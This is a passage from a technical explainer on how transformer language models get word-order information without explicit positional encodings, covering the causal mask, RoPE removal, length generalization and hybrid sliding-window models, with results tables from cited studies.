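Unlike normalization, which mostly keeps numbers at a manageable size, positional encodings give a transformer information about word order. Without them, some transformers treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, because nothing else in the formulas for attention heads and feed-forward layers refers to a token's place in the text. But models that predict the next token work almost as well with no explicit positional encoding (NoPE) as with several common kinds, because the causal mask also gives them information about order.

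### What the causal mask changes

Suppose every token may attend to every other token, including later ones. In a text of $T$ tokens, a head's output at token $i$ is then

$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where the softmax behind the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ also runs over all $T$ tokens.

Without positional encodings, the queries, keys and values depend only on the tokens, and attention's weighted sum of the values is the same in any order. Shuffling the text therefore only shuffles the outputs. The other layers process each token separately, so adding more blocks doesn't help. At every depth, the vector for "bites" is the same in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states formally that if such a transformer accepts a string of symbols, it also accepts every reordering of that string.

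The causal mask breaks this symmetry, but one attention layer isn't enough. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains why with the inputs a b c and b a c. The table lists the tokens the first attention layer can use at each position.

| Position | Input a b c | Input b a c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a, b | a, b |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

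At position 3 the two sets are the same, so the first layer gives the same output there for both inputs. The second layer takes in the first layer's outputs at all three positions, and the output at position 1 differs between the two inputs. From the second layer onward, the output at position 3 can therefore depend on word order.

Suppose a simplified transformer has no residual connections or feed-forward layers, and each attention layer averages the vector at each position with all earlier ones. After one layer, the vector at position 3 is an equal mixture of the three tokens. After two layers, it is 11/18 of the first token, 5/18 of the second and 2/18 of the third, so swapping the first two changes the result. The first token counts most because it is included in every average. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes the same tendency in deeper models, where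 the causal mask gives earlier tokens more influence with each layer and works against the preference for nearby tokens that rotary encoding (RoPE) creates.

In 2019, Irie and three coauthors trained language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers and found that they performed better without sinusoidal positional encodings. The result drew little attention at the time, and many later papers credit it to work from 2022.

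### Language models trained without encodings

That later paper, *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022), compared NoPE with three encodings. Learned encodings, used in GPT-2, are trained vectors added to the embedding. Sinusoidal encodings are also added to the embedding, but are fixed vectors of sines and cosines. ALiBi instead lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

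The first set of models had 247 million parameters and trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 512 tokens. The others followed the design of GPT-3 and trained on 21 billion tokens from the Pile. The table gives validation perplexity.

| Encoding | WikiText-103 | Pile, 125M parameters, 1,024 tokens | Pile, 1.3B, 1,024 tokens | Pile, 1.3B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
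| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 | 12.72 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 | 12.62 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 | 12.06 |

On the Pile with 1,024-token inputs, the largest model's loss was only 0.004 nats higher without positional encodings than with learned ones, and 0.046 nats higher than with ALiBi. The gap to ALiBi was larger in the smallest model, at 0.105 nats. The gap also grew with input length, from 0.022 nats at 256 tokens to 0.065 at 2,048.

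Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. Haviv and colleagues cite earlier work on WikiText-103 in which models that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 0.9 perplexity points. But NoPE came last in every comparison, which is unlikely to be chance. Haviv and colleagues did not test RoPE, which beats NoPE by a larger margin in Kirouane's small models. RoPE also stays ahead throughout training in a comparison by Gelberg and colleagues, who argue that NoPE models are slow to develop attention that depends on position.

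Haviv and colleagues trained probes to test whether the NoPE model represents position at all. A probe is a small network trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. Each probe predicted a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the residual stream after a given layer. The probe at the first layer did no better than chance, but within four layers the probes predicted position fairly well. By the middle of the model, they were about as accurate as probes on the model with learned encodings. Their predictions were less precise for tokens toward the end of the text.

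A successful probe shows that position is available in the stream, but the model might not use it. Haviv and colleagues therefore shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 nats to about 11, roughly what a model would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The model therefore depends on word order, but it may not use absolute positions, since shuffling would also harm a model that tracked only which words are close together.

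The strongest evidence that the causal mask matters comes from a model that lacks it. Haviv and colleagues trained a model similar to BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its perplexity reached between 4.00 and 4.07 with any of the three positional encodings, but stayed at 147.18 with none. The difference is about 3.6 nats, dozens of times larger than any gap between the next-token models. Filling in hidden words is a different task from predicting the next word, but the symmetry argument predicts this failure.

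### Counting by equal attention

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model counts how many tokens each position can attend to. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer can do this, by choosing suitable weights by hand. Their construction uses three entries of the residual stream and assumes that every text opens with a special start marker:

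- The first entry of every embedding is 1. The head builds its keys from this entry alone, so all keys are identical, all scores are equal, and token $t$ gives each of the $t$ tokens it can attend to a weight of $1/t$.
- The second entry is 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. The head uses it as the value.
- The third entry starts at 0, and the head writes its result there.

For the fourth token, the weights are all 0.25 and the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the head outputs 0.25. It outputs 0.1 for the tenth token and 0.01 for the hundredth. The feed-forward layer can then turn $1/t$ into $t$, since a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate any such function.

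This doesn't contradict Irie's point that one layer is too few. After the first layer each token's vector contains its own position, but the last token has not yet received the positions of the others. The second layer can combine them. Kazemnejad and colleagues set two entries of the query at position $t$ to $(1,-t)$ and two entries of the key at position $i$ to $(i,1)$. Their contribution to the attention score is

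$$1\cdot i+(-t)\cdot 1=-(t-i)$$

A token at position 10 thus adds −1 to the score of the token just before it and −9 to that of the first token. The model produces the same kind of distance penalty that ALiBi imposes, but without an explicit encoding.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find others. In Haviv's model, position became readable gradually over the first four layers, which suggests that the model doesn't compute it in a single step. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention weights of small trained models. They found that those of NoPE models were most like those of models with the relative bias from T5, a Google text model, and least like those of models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding. T5's bias adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on how far apart the two tokens are, so the similarity suggests that NoPE models learn to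 use distances more than absolute positions, at least on the small tasks in that experiment.

Reading position from $1/t$ also becomes harder as the text gets longer. The values at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only 0.000001. This may explain why Haviv's probe lost precision late in the text.

With numbers of limited precision, the count eventually fails altogether. If a computer adds up equal weights one by one in the common 32-bit format, a sum of ones stops growing at 16,777,216, because adding another 1 rounds back to the same number. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, study causal transformers that calculate attention this way and have no positional encodings. They prove that no such model, however deep or wide, can decide for texts of every length whether the number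 of tokens is even or odd. Their proof doesn't apply to models with positional encodings, so it doesn't show that an encoding would remove the limit. For texts of ordinary length, the gradual loss of precision matters more.

### Position signals before any training

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found position information in an untrained model. They fed random vectors into a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and no positional encodings, and trained a probe to predict each token's position among 512. The probe succeeded, and its accuracy increased with the number of layers.

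The signal comes from averaging. With small random weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so a head at position $m$ takes a nearly equal average of $m$ unrelated vectors. Such an average gets shorter as $m$ grows, because the vectors partly cancel out. Chi and colleagues derive the variance of each entry in the attention layer's output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_m)=\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With GPT-2's usual values, $d=768$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the variance is 0.094 at the first token, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.00018 at the 512th.

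The signal survives the next LayerNorm, even though LayerNorm gives every vector the same length. Before that step, the residual connection adds the attention output to the token's own embedding, whose entries have a variance of 0.0004 at every position. The attention output accounts for 99.6 per cent of the combined variance at the first token and about 32 per cent at the 512th. LayerNorm rescales the whole vector, which preserves these proportions, so later layers can still use them.

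The same formula explains why BERT gets no such signal. BERT has no causal mask, so every token averages over the whole text and the variance is the same at every position.

Chi and colleagues then examined a NoPE model trained on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was spread almost evenly and the variance fell with position, much as in the untrained model. Higher layers did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they respond more to the meaning of the text.

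Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different signal that arises from the same averaging. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors point in similar directions. If the attention weights are equal and the value vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $m$ and $n$, with $m<n$, is

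$$\cos(o_m,o_n)=\sqrt{m/n}$$

The tenth token's output then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the ninth token's, 0.71 to the fifth's and 0.32 to the first's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Attention compares vectors by their dot products, so a later layer could use these similarities to favour nearby tokens.

### Length or similarity?

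Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals in trained models with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. The models learned to add numbers, reverse strings of digits, find the first occurrence of a digit, or work out how a string had been reordered. For each layer, they calculated how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. They also scored how consistently the lengths of the vectors followed the order of the tokens. For both scores, 1 means perfect order, and random vectors score about 0.5. The table shows the averages over the four tasks.

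| Layer | Order by similarity | Order by vector length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Before training, both signals put the tokens in nearly perfect order in every layer. After training, vector length was the better guide to order only in the first layer, and by the last layer it was little better than chance. Similarly, in almost all layers, a probe could estimate a token's position more accurately from its similarity to the last token than from its variance.

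Vector length may be a weaker signal of order in these tasks than it would be in other text. The formula of Chi and colleagues assumes that all tokens are different, but the strings consist mostly of ten digits. An average of many digits approaches a fixed mixture of the ten embeddings, so its length stops falling. In text with a large vocabulary, the length would keep falling for longer. But the order was nearly perfect before training on the same kind of strings, so the later drop must be due to what the models learned.

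Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither signal can fully explain how their models solve tasks that depend on exact positions, since neither predicts position perfectly. All this evidence is also indirect, because it shows which signals are present in the vectors but not whether the model uses them. A better test would be to disturb one signal in a trained model and see whether the model's answers change.

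Like the other signals, similarity becomes a weaker guide to distance in long texts. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that at position 1,000, a token and the one ten places before it average over sets that are 99 per cent the same. The formula gives a similarity of 0.995, which is hard to tell from that of adjacent tokens. In untrained models with texts of 8,000 tokens, Dawes and colleagues found that the outputs of NoPE attention became too alike to distinguish most distances. Sliding-window attention avoids this problem because it averages over a fixed number of tokens, which is one reason hybrid models can use NoPE layers.

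The mask also gives position information to models that have an encoding. RoPE encodes only distances, yet heads in models that use it still respond to absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) estimates how much of this response comes from the mask by switching the mask off in trained models. Any response that remains must come from the residual stream. This split is approximate because switching off the mask also changes the vectors the model computes.

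### Do models without encodings handle longer texts?

A model with an explicit positional encoding can fail on texts longer than those in training, because they contain positions or distances that were absent from training. A model without the encoding might avoid this problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and following simple commands. They trained transformers with 107 million parameters from scratch on each task, with three seeds per encoding. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples up to 40.

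At the lengths seen in training, nearly all models were almost perfect. On longer examples, NoPE had the best average rank, closely followed by T5's relative bias. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the sinusoidal and rotary encodings did poorly. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and results on strings of 40 symbols may not hold for long documents.

Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on program code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity on the last tokens of each file while giving the models increasing amounts of the preceding text. The table shows the results for files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens.

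| Tokens of context | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| 1,024 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.42 |
| 1,200 | 2.32 | 2.44 | 2.86 |
| 1,400 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 155 |
| 1,600 | 2.86 | 3.70 | 533 |
| 1,800 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 670 |
| 2,048 | 146 | 44.1 | 750 |

RoPE did slightly better than the others within the training length but began to fail soon beyond it. NoPE continued to benefit from more text up to 1,400 tokens, 37 per cent beyond the training length. Kazemnejad and colleagues write that NoPE and ALiBi generalize well up to 1,800 tokens, but their figures show both failing by that length. When they fine-tuned these larger models on the original small tasks, all three performed equally well, probably because the examples were all much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

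Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, reached a similar result with ordinary text. They trained a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048, and compared it with a RoPE model of the same design. On seven tests of commonsense reasoning, NoPE scored 46.2 on average and RoPE scored 46.1. NoPE's perplexity rose sharply when texts were more than about 20 per cent longer than those in training, and RoPE's did so beyond 10 per cent.

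Wang and colleagues noticed that attention became much more spread out at the same text length at which perplexity rose. One cause is that the softmax divides its weight among more tokens in a longer text. Suppose one useful token has a score 8 points above all the others. It receives 59 per cent of the attention in a text of 2,048 tokens, but only 42 per cent in one of 4,096. Multiplying all scores by 1.2 would raise its share in the longer text to 78 per cent. This dilution is gradual, though, so it doesn't explain why the models fail suddenly.

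Multiplying the attention scores by 1.2 extended the NoPE model to about 4,000 tokens without any training, which suggests that spread-out attention causes at least part of the failure. No such factor worked for RoPE. Wang and colleagues also learned a separate factor for each of the model's 704 heads by training on 30 million tokens of long text, which extended the model to 18,000 tokens. The table gives perplexity on books and includes YaRN, a method that extends RoPE by adjusting its rotation angles.

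| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491 | 489 | 600 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores multiplied by 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, one learned factor per head | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

Neither original model is usable at twice its training length. With the best adjustment for each, RoPE handles long texts better than NoPE, and the learned factors also make NoPE worse on short texts. Removing the encoding therefore lets a model work somewhat further past its training length, but this advantage disappears once engineers adjust RoPE for longer texts.

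NoPE did better than RoPE at in-context retrieval. Wang and colleagues hid a five-digit number among irrelevant sentences and asked the models to repeat it. The RoPE model failed as soon as the text exceeded the training length, while the NoPE model still performed well at twice that length, even though its perplexity on books at that length was in the hundreds. On LongBench, a set of 16 practical tasks such as answering questions about documents, the unmodified models read only 2,048 tokens, and NoPE averaged 18.3 points while RoPE averaged 16.5. Extending NoPE to 4,000 tokens raised its average only to 18.5, and extending it to 18,000 lowered the average to 17.0.

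## Do positional encodings matter to the finished model or only to its training?

A language model without positional encodings can infer word order from the causal mask, but it usually ends training with a higher loss than a model with rotary positional encoding (RoPE). Either RoPE improves the finished model's computation, or it only helps the model learn faster. Gelberg and colleagues tested this by training models with RoPE and then removing it, a procedure they call DroPE.

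### What RoPE does to an attention score

To make attention scores depend on distance, RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair like an arrow in a plane:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,q_i^{\top}R^{\,j-i}k_j$$

The matrix $R$ rotates pair number $m$ by the angle $\omega_m=b^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$, where $b$ is usually 10,000. With $d_k=64$ there are 32 pairs. The first turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, while the last takes about 47,000 tokens to turn a full circle. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all the angles are zero, $R$ changes nothing and the formula describes attention without positional encoding (NoPE).

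A head that always attends to the previous token relies mainly on the fast pairs, because their angle changes a lot from one position to the next. A head that attends to particular content relies on the slow pairs, because their rotation hardly disturbs the match between query and key.

### Why NoPE models are slow to use position

If a text repeats a single token, every position in a NoPE model starts with the same vector and therefore has the same key, so token $i$ gives each of the $i$ tokens it can attend to a weight of $1/i$. The values are also identical, so the layer's output is the same at every position, and the same holds in the next layer. Changing the query or key matrix leaves all the weights at $1/i$, so the gradients of the loss with respect to those matrices are exactly zero.

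RoPE makes the scores depend on distance even in this text, so a head can favour some distances over others. Changes to its query and key matrices can strengthen that preference. But the gradients of the loss with respect to those matrices are still zero, because an average of identical values is the same whatever the attention weights. The example therefore shows how RoPE gives a head a positional preference from the start, but not how training reinforces it.

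Gelberg and colleagues measure such preferences with a quantity they call positional bias:

$$A^{c}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},\qquad \sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}=0\ \text{ for every } i$$

The numbers $c_{ij}$ describe a pattern of attention, for example positive for the previous token and negative for all others. $A^c$ is 0 when attention is uniform and high when a head follows the pattern. Its gradient measures how quickly changes to the weights can create the pattern. In untrained models, this gradient was larger with RoPE than without it, for attention to both the current token and the previous one. The difference grew in deeper layers.

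Real texts contain different tokens, but at the start of training their embeddings are small random vectors that lie close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the vectors entering a NoPE model differ from their running average by at most a small $\varepsilon$, then the positional bias and its query and key gradients stay below a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer. The constants don't depend on the text's length.

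This theorem may have little relevance to actual models, because its constants can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and because normalization enlarges the differences between the embeddings before attention reads them, about fiftyfold if their entries start with a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured gradients are better evidence. They are also compatible with the earlier finding that a probe can read position from an untrained NoPE model, since the information can be in the residual stream before any head has learned to use it.

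### Removing RoPE late in training

Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from half-billion-parameter models at different points in a training run of 16,000 steps, each of about a million tokens. The last column, calculated from the perplexities, gives the loss relative to the model that kept RoPE throughout.

| RoPE removed | Validation perplexity | Extra loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (NoPE) | 23.77 | 0.090 |
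| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 | 0.032 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 | 0.0005 |
| Never | 21.72 | 0 |

The model that lost RoPE after 14,000 steps and the NoPE model have the same final design and trained for equally long, so their difference of 0.09 nats must come from how they were trained. A transformer of this size can predict text just as well without RoPE as with it, but training without it from random weights didn't reach that result within 16,000 steps. A much longer run might narrow the gap. RoPE also seems to help for much of training, not only at the start, since the model that lost it halfway had 8,000 steps left to adapt and still ended behind.

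The near-perfect match is less certain because the two models had different learning rate schedules. After removing RoPE at step 14,000, Gelberg and colleagues restarted the learning rate and raised it to 0.001, more than three times its earlier peak. The model that kept RoPE had no restart. If the restart lowers the loss by itself, a RoPE model trained the same way might have reached a slightly lower loss than the model without RoPE.

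They also removed RoPE from models that other groups had already trained, then trained them further at the original text length, a step they call recalibration. SmolLM-360M, a small open model that Hugging Face had trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered more than 95 per cent of its average score on six multiple-choice tests after less than 5 billion tokens of recalibration. The original model averaged 53.1 per cent and guessing would score about 33, so 95 per cent of its score corresponds to about 87 per cent of its margin over guessing.

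After the longest recalibration, 120 billion tokens or a fifth of its original training, SmolLM-360M averaged 53.4, slightly above its original score. No control model kept RoPE through the same extra training. SmolLM-1.7B went from 60.25 to 60.62 after only 20 billion tokens, 2 per cent of its original training. Llama2-7B was also recalibrated on 20 billion tokens, but Gelberg and colleagues report its scores only on long documents, so it's unclear how much of its ordinary performance it kept.

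After removing RoPE from SmolLM-360M, Gelberg and colleagues also added normalization of the queries and keys, because training sometimes became unstable. They tested the effect of the normalization at three learning rates. The table gives the final loss.

| Peak learning rate | Without query-key normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 2.713 | 3.102 |
| 0.0003 | 2.530 | 2.555 |
| 0.001 | 6.334 | 2.496 |

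At the two lower learning rates, recalibration works without query-key normalization and reaches a lower loss than with it. At the highest rate, recalibration fails without normalization but gives the best result with it. Normalization therefore mainly makes fast training possible here, much as it does elsewhere in the transformer. The model trained from scratch had no query-key normalization, so its match with RoPE doesn't depend on that normalization.

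These experiments don't show that the original models ignored RoPE. A head that used the fast pairs to find the previous token loses that ability when RoPE is removed, and recalibration has to build a replacement from other signals, such as those from the causal mask. Gelberg and colleagues did not trace how the recalibrated models do this.

### Longer texts after removal

The practical reason to remove RoPE is that it makes long texts difficult for the model. SmolLM-360M was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Over that length, 11 of the 32 pairs in each head don't complete a full circle. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token reaches about 2 radians after 2,048 tokens. In a text twice as long, it reaches about 4 radians, which it never reached in training.

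Engineers usually slow these pairs down for longer texts, as YaRN does. Halving the speed keeps the angle within 2 radians, but it gives a token 1,000 places back the angle that a token 500 places back used to have. This most affects heads that search by content, since they depend on slow pairs. Gelberg and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN hardly changed the average pattern of a positional head but moved a content head's attention to different tokens.

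YaRN kept perplexity low in the long-text experiments by Wang, Ji and colleagues, but low perplexity doesn't mean the model uses the whole text. When Gelberg and colleagues gave a model texts of up to twice its training length, YaRN performed about as well as cutting off the earlier part of the text. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model failed to find information far back in the text.

They tested such in-context retrieval by hiding four sentences, each linking a keyword to a seven-digit number, in a collection of essays. They used the models trained from scratch, and the test texts were twice as long as those in training. The table gives the success rate in per cent. NTK is another method of slowing RoPE's rotations, and the hybrid model combines sliding-window attention with NoPE layers.

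| Model | Numbers for several keywords | Number for one of four keywords | All numbers for one keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE from scratch | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Hybrid with NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| RoPE removed late | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The model that lost RoPE late did best on all three tests, though it still failed most of the time. On an easier test with a single hidden number, SmolLM-360M without RoPE succeeded 75 per cent of the time at twice its training length and 52 per cent at eight times that length. With RoPE and YaRN together, the rates were 48 per cent at twice the length and 12 per cent at eight times.

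The advantage is smaller on practical tasks. On four tasks from LongBench, SmolLM-360M averaged 19.4 points without RoPE and 12.9 with YaRN. Across all of LongBench, it scored 13.81 without RoPE and 13.07 with YaRN. Llama2-7B averaged 26.1 on three of the tasks without RoPE, 21.9 with NTK and 20.0 unmodified.

These models needed no training on long texts, but they did need their attention scores adjusted. Gelberg and colleagues multiplied the scores by $1+0.412\ln s$ for the model trained from scratch and by $1+0.103\ln s$ for SmolLM-360M, where $s$ is the length of the text divided by the training length. At twice the training length, the factors are 1.29 and 1.07. They chose the two constants by minimizing perplexity on long texts. Removing RoPE therefore leaves some of the difficulty with long texts, because attention still spreads over more tokens.

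### Large models with NoPE layers

Developers of several recent hybrid models avoid RoPE's problem with distance by using NoPE in the full-attention layers from the start. Command R7B, for example, has three sliding-window layers with RoPE for every full-attention layer with NoPE. RoPE then only has to handle distances within the window, however long the text is.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, goes further. It has no explicit positional encoding in any layer, according to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, also describes the model as using NoPE throughout, and knows of no earlier model near the frontier that did so. According to Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and can process texts of a million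 tokens. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a type of recurrent layer, and 24 full-attention layers.

SGLang attributes Kimi K3's information about token positions to the KDA layers. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state after each token, so the order of the tokens affects the state. Such layers can also let old information fade. If a layer keeps 90 per cent of its state at each step, a token's contribution shrinks to 35 per cent after ten steps. KDA varies the rate with the content of the text, but a token's age still affects how much of it remains. Three KDA layers come before each full-attention layer except the last, which directly follows another full-attention layer.

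We can't tell from a single successful model whether RoPE would have improved it. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, compared RoPE with NoPE in models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens in texts of about 4,000 tokens. The models combined full attention with either sliding-window attention or recurrent layers. In both types of hybrid, using NoPE instead of RoPE for full attention improved results on long texts, including texts longer than those in training.

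Mixing RoPE and NoPE helped even models that used full attention in every layer. Liu and colleagues measured a lower training loss with NoPE in some layers and RoPE in the rest than with RoPE everywhere. When they mixed RoPE and NoPE heads within each layer, three RoPE heads for every NoPE head worked best in most cases, and a larger share of NoPE made the models worse at handling longer texts. NoPE therefore slows training when a model uses it everywhere, but a limited amount can help when other heads or layers provide positional information.

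### How sliding windows mark distance

Dawes and colleagues explain how a NoPE layer can obtain distances from the sliding-window layers before it. Assume that a window covers $w$ tokens and that a head gives each of them equal weight, which is roughly what happens before training. The output at position $i$ is then the average

$$y_i=\frac1w\sum_{r=0}^{w-1}o_{i-r}$$

where the vectors $o$ are the contributions of the individual tokens. Suppose these vectors are unrelated and equally long. The windows of two tokens $d$ places apart share $w-d$ contributions, so the dot product of their outputs is $(w-d)\lVert o\rVert^2/w^2$. The squared length of each output is $\lVert o\rVert^2/w$. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the cosine similarity:

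$$\cos(y_i,y_{i-d})=1-\frac dw\qquad\text{for } d\le w$$

The table compares a 128-token window with NoPE attention over the whole text at position 8,000. The similarity is zero beyond the window.

| Distance | Sliding window of 128 | Full NoPE attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.935 |

With the sliding window, the similarity falls by half over 64 tokens anywhere in the text, whereas with full attention it hardly changes over that distance. The window's signal has a limited range, which additional layers can extend. A second sliding-window layer averages the outputs of the first, so two tokens can share some of their sources even when they are almost twice the window's length apart.

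The residual connection carries these similarities to the next full-attention layer, where a head compares tokens through its query and key matrices. These matrices are unrelated at the start of training, so similar tokens don't yet receive higher scores. Training can align the matrices so that similar tokens score higher, and the head then attends more to nearby tokens without any positional encoding.

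Dawes and colleagues trained models with 120 million and 350 million parameters that alternated sliding-window and NoPE layers. This preference appeared early in training and persisted in NoPE layers throughout the model. The researchers found a similar effect in hybrids with KDA layers, which fits SGLang's account of Kimi K3. Other researchers had found that probes could recover a token's absolute position from models with only NoPE attention but not from hybrids, so the hybrids seem to represent distances instead.

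The formula predicts a steeper signal for smaller windows, and Dawes and colleagues confirmed this for windows of 64 to 4,096 tokens. Smaller windows also gave a lower loss, although they require less computation. When Dawes and colleagues removed RoPE from the sliding-window layers as well, models with small windows still worked, but performance collapsed with large ones. This suggests the models depend on the signal. The evidence is indirect because changing the window changes more than the similarity of nearby tokens. Models with only NoPE attention have also trained normally on shorter texts, so the collapse may have another cause, such as unstable training.

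### Is position unnecessary, or does another part supply it?

Every successful model without encodings has another source of information about order. Models that lose RoPE late in training still have the causal mask, and hybrids also have recurrent layers or sliding windows. The BERT-like model without encodings had none of these and failed. The finished models therefore need information about order, even if it doesn't have to come from an explicit encoding.

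The replacement may not provide the same information. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) studied how models retrieve an item from a list. A typical prompt lists which objects are in which boxes and ends with a question about which box contains the hat. A model can find the box by using the hat's position in the list, by matching the hat itself, or by carrying a pointer straight to the answer. To distinguish these methods, they copied internal vectors from one prompt into another whose list was arranged differently, so that each method led to a different answer.

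They tested 22 open models on 29 such tasks and calculated the ratio of each model's retrieval by position to its retrieval by the two content-based methods. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in all 9 models that varied the encoding between layers. The second group is broad enough to include Gemma-3, which uses RoPE in every layer but with different rotation speeds in local and global layers. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

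For a controlled test, Enouen and Galhotra used three models from other researchers, each with 665 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. One uses full attention and RoPE in every layer. The other two alternate between layers with full attention and layers with attention limited to windows of 128 tokens. Of these two, one uses RoPE in every layer and the other uses NoPE in the full-attention layers. RULER is a set of 13 tests on long texts. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100, except the ratio in the first row.

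| Measure | Full attention, RoPE | Hybrid, RoPE everywhere | Hybrid with NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by place relative to content | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe accuracy, place in the list | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Probe accuracy, object | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| RULER, overall | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| RULER, numbers for several keywords | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Number for one of four keywords | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
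| Same, with two of four words shared | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers moved retrieval toward content, but sliding windows alone did not. The probes suggest a reason, because whether an object came third or fourth in a list was harder to read from the hybrid with NoPE, while the object itself was just as easy to identify. A signal of how close two tokens are within a window doesn't directly give an item's place in a long list.

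The hybrid with NoPE was much better at collecting several numbers from a text but worse at choosing one number among four when each keyword consisted of four words. Its disadvantage grew from 9 points to 27 when two of those words were the same in every keyword. Similar keywords are harder to tell apart by content alone, and a model that also uses position has a second way to distinguish them.

Gelberg and colleagues found that removing RoPE late improved performance on a similar choice among four keywords. But they tested on texts twice as long as those in training, a length at which unmodified RoPE fails completely. Enouen and Galhotra tested all three models at their training length, where RoPE's positional information is still reliable and its loss is easier to see. They expect the shift toward content to weaken as the sliding window approaches the length of the text, but they have not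 yet tested this.

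## Which parts of attention have to be learned?

Hybrid models depend more on attention's ability to match tokens by content when their full-attention layers don't use RoPE. In a standard transformer, attention mixes information between tokens using weights that depend on the text, and training sets the matrices that decide which queries match which keys. Researchers can test how much each of these properties adds by using models that mix tokens in the same way for every text, or that match queries to keys by an untrained rule.

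### Freezing queries and keys, or the whole pattern

Dong and colleagues compared a standard Llama-style transformer with three altered versions, and searched for good training settings for each one.

- **Frozen-QK** has random, untrained query and key matrices, but its attention weights still depend on the text.
- **MixiT** uses the same random mixing matrix for every text.
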